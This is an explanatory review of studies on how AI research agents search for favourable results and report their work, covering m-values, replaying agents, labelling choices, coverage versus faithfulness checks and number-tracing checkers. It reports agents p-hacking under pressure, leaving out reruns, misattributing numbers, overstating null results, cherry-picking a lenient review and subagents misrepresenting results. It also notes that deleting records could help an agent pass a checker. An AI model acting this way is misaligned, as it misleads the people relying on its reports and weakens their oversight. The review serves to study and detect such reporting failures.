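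Agents do have such habits. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question and compared the resulting models with those of 20 human teams. No agent model matched any human model on all 174 recorded decisions. A quarter of the human teams used multilevel models, which treat respondents as grouped by country and year, but only one Claude Code run and no Codex runs did. Claude Code's usual main model included both the number of immigrants and the yearly flow, which none of the 342 human models did.

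Miao and colleagues report that 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that also appeared among their agents' analyses. Matching by model type is a much coarser comparison, and it leaves one in five human analyses without a counterpart. They also rebuilt the reference set with Codex, and the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05. But a rule that never flagged anything would be right about 86% of the time, and the agreement doesn't rule out blind spots that the two agents share.

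The review that decides which analyses are plausible is also a weak point. One human analysis had a z-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the reference set, or some 65 analyses, must have scored at least that low. Such a score probably comes from treating thousands of respondents in one country as separate evidence about that country's immigration, when the immigration figures cover only about 107 combinations of country and year. Many statisticians would call that a major error. If such analyses were removed, the reference set would be narrower and more human results would be flagged.

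Including agents with strong beliefs has the opposite problem. They make up two thirds of the agents behind the reference set, and they searched for results that suited them. The researchers include them because opposed agents find analyses that a neutral one would never try. But this also widens the set, so a cherry-picked result can look ordinary if enough agents searched for similar results.

For these reasons, an m-value can't prove that a team searched for its result. A team that planned its analysis in advance may land in the tail by accident, and a team that searched through 100 analyses may settle on a result near the middle. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which used agents to run alternative analyses of published papers, treats an unusual specification as informative but says it doesn't establish selective reporting or what the author intended. The manager could use an m-value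 to learn whether 1.9 points is a typical result across the ways someone might have evaluated the detector, provided that people who know the factory have checked the list of ways.

### Stated beliefs and explicit pressure

Telling an agent what to believe had less effect in other experiments than Miao and colleagues' results suggest. Alizadeh and colleagues gave an anti-immigration belief to agents working on the same immigration question, and the average estimates hardly changed. In a third set of runs, they told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

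| | Ordinary instructions | Stated belief | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The increases in the middle column are well within chance, but the change from 2 to 18 is not, and it happened even though Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The agent produced this change mostly by leaving out the rule for deciding. With ordinary instructions, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule the agent had written down in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under pressure, only 2 did. A missing rule would still be a poor test for readers to use, since half of the ordinary conclusions also lacked one.

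The two studies measured different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement about stated beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the models that an agent ran, so an agent that ran a balanced set and then reported only its favourite would show no shift. Their agents also used newer language models and did not go through ten rounds with a reminder of their beliefs in each.

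*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents adjust their statistics to please the user. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, ordinary or directional framing shifted estimates only modestly, while explicit pressure could inflate them. Hall, a co-author of the study, writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents were surprisingly responsible and even objected to attempts at p-hacking, but that their safeguards were easy to overcome.

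Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found the same pattern in 4,946 runs with four language models and three datasets. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams looked for racial bias in football referees' red cards, and 20 found significant evidence. Each agent received one of five framings, from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking framings, depending on the dataset.

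In this study, an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder framings and 53% to 57% under the two that encouraged a search. It also noted specification search, among other problems, more often under those two framings. This is a much clearer signal than Miao and colleagues' reviewers got from summaries, though the auditor also rejected runs for unrelated mistakes. The framing still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed, so the auditor missed a good deal.

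An agent may also search without any stated belief or obvious pressure. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents analysed identical numbers differently depending on what the numbers were supposed to represent, and notes that the beliefs behind such choices rarely enter the record. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, rather than the 5% expected from a single test. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the rates expected from running about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively, and reporting the best result.

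Many users would consider that an ordinary request. Some agents noticed the problem and corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but the correction didn't work because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

### Running the agent again

Gunsilius and colleagues have a way to detect the search without a list of plausible analyses. They reset the agent and run it many times with the same prompt on random subsamples of the data. Some subsamples make the original analysis look good and others don't. If the agent chooses that analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, its choice didn't depend on the result.

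The measure is how often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the one reported, divided by how often it picks the analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects it for the agent's selection. A p-value of 0.03 with a ratio of 2 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction lowered the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet its ratio was 2.42. An agent's statement that it didn't search is therefore weak evidence that it didn't, even if nothing suggests it is lying.

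We can't replay a human researcher's work this way, because the researcher would remember the first attempt. But replaying an agent requires the data, the exact agent and the original prompt, and someone has to pay for the repeated runs. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the results. If the user read three disappointing reports, changed the prompt each time and kept the fourth, replaying the fourth would not reveal the first three.

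### Choices made while labelling the data

Changing the prompt can also change the data. Researchers often have a language model label text, such as by marking which speeches are about the economy, and then run statistics on the labels. An AI research agent does much the same when it asks another model to grade a chatbot's answers. In both cases, the researcher or agent has to choose the model, the prompt wording, the settings and how to turn answers into categories. Each choice could change the results, but by the time the analysis begins, the labels look like ordinary data.

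In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Most of these errors were missed effects. But for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a true effect, at least one combination gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

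Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error. This fits the other results, since no wording was reliably safer, but each new one gave another chance of a false positive. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes how a researcher could similarly adjust prompts, settings or output format until the desired result appears.

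An m-value would normally miss this kind of search. Agentic Bootstrap keeps the data fixed, so if the labels are already in the dataset, every analysis in the reference set uses the same labels. To detect the search, the agents would have to redo the labelling with other models and prompts. Miao and colleagues' approach allows this in principle, but they haven't tried it.

In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) ask researchers to record how they arrived at their final prompt and, preferably, to avoid language models for most data analysis. Baumann and colleagues' results support a less drastic precaution. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed the two without a statistical correction. However, such a small sample misses many real effects.

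## Why do checks for hallucination miss omissions?

The manager deciding about the defect detector could run the agent's summary through a hallucination check, software that compares each statement in a summary with its source. The summary would pass because its only sentence matches a result in the log. Researchers developed these checks to catch summaries that add or distort information, which they measured separately from omissions.

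### What counts as a hallucination

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source doesn't support. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent or contradict something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that can't be inferred from it.

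The study's example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, which was an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival. Another model added that the election was in 2016. This was correct, but it was an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't give the year. A statement can therefore be true and still unfaithful to the source, although more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

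In the invented project, reporting a lead of 2.9 points when the logged figure is 1.9 would be an intrinsic hallucination, and reporting a successful trial at a second factory that is not in the log would be an extrinsic one.

Maynez and colleagues had people check 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, and more than 70% of the summaries written by models contained a hallucination. To measure one thing at a time, the researchers told the checkers to assess only hallucinations and not the quality of the summary. A summary of an article about a vote would therefore have got a perfect score even if it left out the result, as long as everything it did say was right.

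### Two ratios

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, score a summary on both properties. With their "completeness" renamed coverage, the two main ratios are

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

coverage = facts that matter and are in the summary ÷ all facts that matter.

In one worked example, a summary has one correct sentence out of three, so its faithfulness is 33%. It includes three of the four key facts, so its coverage is 75%.

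To measure faithfulness, a checker takes each statement in the summary and looks for support in the source, so it never looks for facts that the summary leaves out. To measure coverage, the checker has to start from the source, list the facts that matter and look for each one in the summary.

The invented summary contains one statement, that the new method beats the baseline by 1.9 points. The log supports it, so faithfulness is 1/1, or 100%. For coverage, suppose the manager wants to know six things:

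- the 1.9-point lead
- the number of runs that the agent launched and finished
- the six runs that crashed or that the agent stopped
- the abandoned branch
- the spread of scores on the kept branch
- the change of metric.

The summary includes only the lead, so its coverage is 1/6, or 17%. If the agent added that it had finished 20 of 26 runs, coverage would double and faithfulness would stay at 100%.

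### Deciding which facts matter

The coverage score depends on that list. If the six lost runs failed because a disk was full, the manager could drop them from the list, and coverage would rise to 1/5. If the agent wrote the list and considered only the lead important, coverage would be 100%. Song and colleagues think people are best suited to choose the key facts because they understand the priorities of their field. If nobody has written a list, their software can extract one from a reference summary, but an agent's project doesn't come with a reference summary.

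*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions without searching the summary for the missing fact. A language model calculates how probable the summary is, given the source, and then does so again after one fact in the source is changed, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds". The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact, and change little if the summary omits it.

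Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact. Given one summary that included its fact and one that left its fact out, the method would rank them correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best alternative they tested. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affects the probabilities. After a correction for this, the figure was only 59% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and they place that choice outside the scope of their method. The manager could use it to test whether the summary depends on there having been 20 runs, but would first have to think of asking about the number of runs.

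Hospitals have a better starting point because doctors have written summaries of patients' stays for decades. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 admissions to develop a model that predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. When an AI writes a new summary, the software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the notes and lists those that the summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged which sentences were important.

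Published papers and their abstracts would be the obvious equivalent training data for research, but they are selective themselves. *Less is More* (2026) cites studies in which biomedical abstracts left out harms or drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found distorted presentation in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. A model trained on such examples would probably learn that failed runs don't belong in a summary, so it wouldn't flag their omission.

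Even a good list for one reader may be wrong for another. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates summaries of clinical trials separately for each audience. Doctors need accurate information on side effects and dosing, while organisations that pay for treatment need to know how it compares with the alternatives. It also gives its lowest faithfulness score to a summary with a material omission, but the person or model giving the score still has to know what each audience needs.

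In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that shortening a summary makes it more valuable only up to a point. Beyond that, it loses the conditions under which its claims hold, and the reader can no longer act on it safely. Where that point lies depends on the reader's question. They worry most about a summary that was good enough for its original purpose but is later used for another. For example, an engineer might need only one sentence to decide whether to look at the defect project, and then forward it to the manager, who uses it to decide whether to replace the detector. Comparing the sentence with the log can't detect this, because the sentence hasn't changed. Spitale and Germani describe the problem as a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked a machine-written summary from its original purpose to its later uses.

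### When models summarise published papers

Some omissions affect the wording of what remains, and researchers can count those. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a result as true of a whole category, stated it in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation.

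One original text reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, which made the claim broader than the original.

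Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Generalised conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in these three models' summaries than in the original abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. None of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the abstracts.

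Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who summarised the same clinical articles for a medical journal's digest. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. These experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more often than they did.

The percentages probably overstate the harm, because even changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts. None of the ten models is current, so repeating the study with the models that agents use today could give quite different results. Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems for a similar fault, but with a different measure, so we can't tell from the two studies whether models have improved.

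*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. If models rate such statements as more credible than people do, they may be less likely to include qualifications. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This drop is consistent with models removing caution from the text they help to write, but other changes in the field could also explain it.

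The one-sentence summary of the defect project has the same fault. It says in the present tense that the new method beats the baseline, but the log shows only that one run beat it, by 1.9 points on F1. A strict checker could mark the sentence as unsupported, which would lower the summary's faithfulness from 100% to zero. The agent could fix this by writing that run 17 scored 1.9 points above the baseline on F1. That sentence would pass any checker, but the manager still wouldn't know about the other runs or the change of metric.

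Omissions that leave no trace in the wording are harder to count, but they often outnumber hallucinations where researchers have counted them. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, four models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. In 64 to 68 of its answers, each model left out information that experts had included, while only 0 to 7 answers per model contained a hallucination or distortion. Most omissions about findings were minor, but those about methods were more significant. The experts' answers were also incomplete, since each model gave correct information in 51 to 62 answers that the experts had left out.

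Summaries of hospital records show a similar imbalance. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Lin and colleagues report 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 summaries.

### When agents summarise their own work

A summary of a published paper is relatively easy to check. The paper's authors have already selected and organised the material, and other people have read the paper and can say what the summary left out. When an agent summarises its own project, the source is a log that may run to thousands of pages and that nobody else has read. The agent also makes the first selection of material itself.

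*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in thousands of sessions from real software projects. A typical session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the final messages referred to 9.4% of the actions.

That coverage figure weights every action equally, but readers don't need to hear about each file an agent opened. It is also a weak indicator of whether the work was good, because reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. But because coverage is low, the agent's choice of what to mention largely determines what the reader learns.

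The study also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work it did. This would be worrying in research, because an agent that planned to use accuracy and switched to F1 might write a report that reads as if it had followed the plan.

Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, then checked how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in each of the other two. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its log contains the whole plan, so no report it writes can match the plan better than the log. This biases the score towards the log when agents follow their plans. When agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports usually matched the plan better than the log, which the scoring method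 doesn't guarantee.

### Tracing numbers to the right run

Numbers are the easiest part of an agent's report to check automatically, since software can search for them in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how well this works on papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Of the 256 numbers they labelled by hand, 211 were results and the rest were settings or other values. The files supported 158 of the results as the papers described them. Another 47 were in the files but misattributed, and only 6 were missing from the files. After an adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed and 19% were missing.

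Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the new method with a baseline's result. In one, the agent reported the result of a single seed as an average over three. Another gave a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

A search that checks only whether a number appears in the files misses most such errors. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. An agent's files contain so many values that most numbers will match one of them. When the researchers altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered numbers still had a match.

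They therefore built a checker that also compares words. For each number in the paper, it collects the words around it, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. For each matching value in the result files, it collects the words in the value's label and file name. It then calculates

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both sets together × words around the number in the paper).

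One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, above the required 0.12.

A number can still get a high score by coincidence if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. So the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, numbers that differ slightly from the reported one. For 0.8749, these range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than all ten.

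The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct according to the human labels, a precision of 92%. Most of its protection against misattribution comes from comparing words. The decoy test added no precision in the labelled sample, but it reduced the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. It would therefore matter most if an agent had invented a result.

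The checker is so strict that it misses most of the correct numbers. The researchers' estimates imply that, in a paper with 100 reported results, it would certify about 23, of which 22 would be correct. About 44 of the other 77 would also be correct, so the checker finds only about a third of the correct numbers. It misses some because they are in sentences with several results, which makes the words harder to match. For others, it picks the wrong entry or finds that the decoys match equally well.

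The 1.9-point lead in the defect project could easily go uncertified. The agent might have calculated it while writing, leaving only the two scores in the files. Or the files might list every run's lead under similar labels, so that decoys such as 1.7 and 2.1 may match just as well. In either case, a manager who treated an uncertified number as false would reject a true result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers. Among the 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, it recognised 97% of the supported ones, but in the full sample it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The language model and the checker make different mistakes, so using both helps. Of the numbers not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

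### A second opinion on the papers

The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded its own papers along with the other submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. The two judges disagreed about 8 submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on 7 of them.

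| Agents from | Share of integrity criteria failed, official judge | Share failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's bias towards its own papers seems unlikely to explain their lead. The failure rate fell by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents, which could mean that Claude favours papers by related models. But the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and OpenAI's rate couldn't have fallen by more than 3.5 points. The absolute pass rate is less reliable than the ranking, since changing the judge and its software doubled the pass rate.

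The official judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number checker, applied to 99 submissions, certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results, which Opus 5.5 mostly reported correctly, and ignored the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers by hand.

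### What a perfect checker would miss

A checker that certified every supported number and rejected every unsupported one would catch some selective reporting, but not all of it. If the agent described 1.9 points as the new method's average lead, the checker would find that the figure came from a single run and reject it. But if the agent wrote only that a run had beaten the baseline by 1.9 points, the checker would correctly certify the number, whether the agent had finished one run or 20, because it looks up only the numbers that the agent chose to report.

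The official judge had a criterion for selective reporting, but papers failed it only 5% of the time, compared with 52% for the criterion that the paper must match the code. Perhaps these agents rarely reported selectively, but most submissions also lacked the records a judge would need to notice it.

Judging agents only on faithfulness could discourage them from disclosing problems. Suppose each statement an agent writes has a 98% chance of being fully supported, independently of the others. A one-sentence summary then has a 98% chance of passing a check that allows no errors. If the agent adds 19 sentences about failed runs and changes of plan, the chance falls to 67% (0.98^20), even though the longer summary is more useful.

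Poor record-keeping could also help an agent pass the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built. If the agent in the defect project saved the leads of all 20 finished runs, the decoys might match them as well as the real result does, and the checker would not certify the 1.9 points. Deleting the other 19 results would leave the decoys with nothing to match, making the same number more likely to pass.

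## Do AI agents ever report failure openly?

Automatic checks give an agent little reason to mention its failed runs, but some agents have mentioned them anyway. The best-documented cases come from Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom had expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer, and the paper's original authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. One question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its persona. For the other, agents had to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to six days and $3,000 per question.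 They could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF, and were aiming for at least a "weak accept".

A reviewer that sees only the PDF can't notice a missing experiment, so the agents had a chance to cheat. Before sharing any results, the researchers surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Of the eleven whose answers were counted for this question, seven expected an agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, and four expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment.

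The researchers then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, they spent over a hundred hours on the logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. In the final paper on personas, for example, the agents conceded that their approach was no better than a rival one when both had the same capacity.

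Subagents were less reliable. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent hallucinated or misrepresented a result, and the coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft. But the researchers had told it to double-check its subagents' work, so we don't know what it would have done without that instruction.

The coordinating agent in the detector project also caught an error in its statistics after a replication briefly seemed to reverse its negative finding. It was right to check, though it might have checked less carefully if the replication had agreed with the paper it was already writing.

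The researchers repeated the detector project with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software. This agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and its experiments were again too small. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

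Three projects are too few to rule out a high rate of concealment. If agents hid something in half of all such projects, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing three projects with no concealment. Because none of the three succeeded, they show that agents can report a failure when it is the main result, but not whether an agent with a successful method would mention the eight that failed.

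### Small tests that found nothing

Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The core team disagreed and, in this experiment, reserved the term for a paper that gets a high score by misleading the reviewer with a marketable but unsupported claim. Either way, a negative result can mislead readers if the agent hasn't looked hard enough.

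The first detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, and the agent's own AI reviewer made the same objection. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the agent had reported its experiments correctly but drawn a conclusion about all the experiments it hadn't run.

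The agents' tests also had low statistical power, meaning they had little chance of detecting an effect that was really there. Suppose a new method truly gains d points, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the agent runs each method n times. The chance of a significant result in the right direction is about

Φ(d ÷ (s × √(2/n)) − 1.96),

where Φ is again the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve is below a given value.

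In the invented defect project, s was 1 point. If a method is 1 point better than the baseline and the agent runs each once, the chance of detecting the gain is about 11%. An agent that tested six such methods this way, with a fresh baseline run each time, would find nothing about half the time, even though all six work. It would need 16 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a single 1-point gain. In the reverse problem, with twenty tests of useless treatments, a reader needed to know the number of tests, but here the reader needs to know how large an effect the tests could have missed.

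Kirgis and colleagues note that their design may have encouraged the overstatement, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain. A claim of impossibility looks more like a paper than an admission that the agent tried several approaches and ran out of ideas.

### Honest papers that were hard to use

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers still said the agents had covered the limitations adequately, and Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty but said it sometimes overstated its limitations. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". Nguyen could not quickly pick out what was important.

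According to the logs, when an AI reviewer criticised the soundness of the work, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of running a better experiment. The agents' own reviewer never accepted the work in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer mentioned the most serious problems, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. In one review of the persona paper, the reviewer complained about a 40-line block of hedging in which the agents argued with hypothetical reviewers. The researchers had already intervened once to ask for more accessible rewrites.

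A list of disclosures can therefore be complete and still not help the reader. In the defect project, the manager wanted six facts. Suppose the agent's report lists all six among 66 equally prominent statements in random order, and the manager reads the first ten. The report's coverage is 100%, but on average the manager sees fewer than one of the six.

Readers also suspected selection despite full disclosure. Africa thought the persona results clearly came from post hoc choices, partly because the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. The log review found nothing hidden, but hand-picking can favour a result even when done openly.

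The agents were also less balanced when reporting the reviews of their papers. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the agents' own reviewer gave far more negative reviews. In their final reports, both agents cited the lenient review as important context.

### 936 agents in shared laboratories

A much larger study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared in November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers before peer review. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 35 human-run laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, while the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments, criticised one another in chat rooms and published 936 studies with code and data. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

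Maier counts 32 public self-corrections by agents in the first laboratory before their studies came out, often within hours. These came from 20 of the laboratory's 62 agents. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and said it was doing so right away because the correction shouldn't wait until the end. We can't treat 20 out of 62 as a rate of honesty, since some of the other 42 may have had nothing to correct. But the agents made these corrections voluntarily, even though it meant giving up their headline claims.

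The agents also published many negative results. Only 22.6% of their studies reported that the main hypothesis was supported, compared with the roughly 92% that Chauhan gives for psychology papers. The two fields differ too much for a precise comparison, and weak hypotheses would also lower the agents' figure, but researchers who hid most of their failures could hardly produce a figure this low. In some groups, agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. Maier adds that agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. This is encouraging for whole studies that fail, but we can't tell from citation counts whether a successful study left out its failed runs.

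The agents often described negative results incorrectly. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68%, or about 375, treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake the detector agent made. According to Times Higher Education, the researchers found that agents frequently overstated null findings when evaluation relied on the text alone. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one group of results, an apparent "collapse" of self-improvement was really thousands of error messages from a service receiving too many requests.

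One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, with agents as authors, editors and referees. The referees normally read only the text. When a credit outage made them unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found that none of it fully matched the claims. In one, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, so the failures were missing from the data as well as the paper. Soon after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

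These problems give reason to doubt the study's most favorable scores. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores for matching claims to evidence as 9.32 out of 10 for the agents and 7.23 for people. But the judges read only the text, and an abstract can read well even if it overstates a null result. Maier also reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

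### Why agents disclose in some settings and not others

The table compares these two studies with two in which agents left out reruns or unwelcome results.

| Setting | Models | What agents were trying to produce | Who checked the work | What happened to unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | A paper good enough for a top conference | AI reviewers reading the paper | They became the main finding |
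| Shared laboratories | About two thirds of agents used Claude | A published study | Other agents, some of which ran the code | Agents often published them but overstated what they proved |
| InnovationEval | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | A method that beats a strong baseline | People reading transcripts afterwards | Agents played down or left out reruns that inflated the score |
| *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* | GPT-6.1 Sol | A paper on a question the agent chose | A second model with the plans and records | Two of five draft abstracts left them out or played them down until review |

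The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol reported a negative result openly in one setting and left out its reruns in another. But it does matter. In the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues on data without effects, GPT-6.1 Sol reported false positives far more often than Claude Opus 5.5, though that experiment tested how agents search, which is related to what they disclose but distinct from it.

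Alizadeh and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues both varied the prompt while keeping the data fixed, so we can be fairly confident that telling an agent to look for support changes its conclusions. None of the four studies in the table tested whether telling an agent to disclose works equally well. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* was told to disclose, but that evidently isn't always enough. Two of the agent's five final papers reported a negative or null main result, although the first abstract of one had claimed a benefit.

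Having a score to maximise may explain the difference. An agent in InnovationEval could raise its score by repeating a run until chance produced a good result, while an agent writing a paper for a reviewer gains less from one lucky run. This is conjecture, because the two evaluations also differed in their tasks, software and instructions. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had a target, and they missed it every time without concealing the failure. In controlled trials from the study of 936 agents, seeing one another's scores made agents crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. Those trials support the idea that scores change what agents try, but they are not evidence of an effect on reporting.

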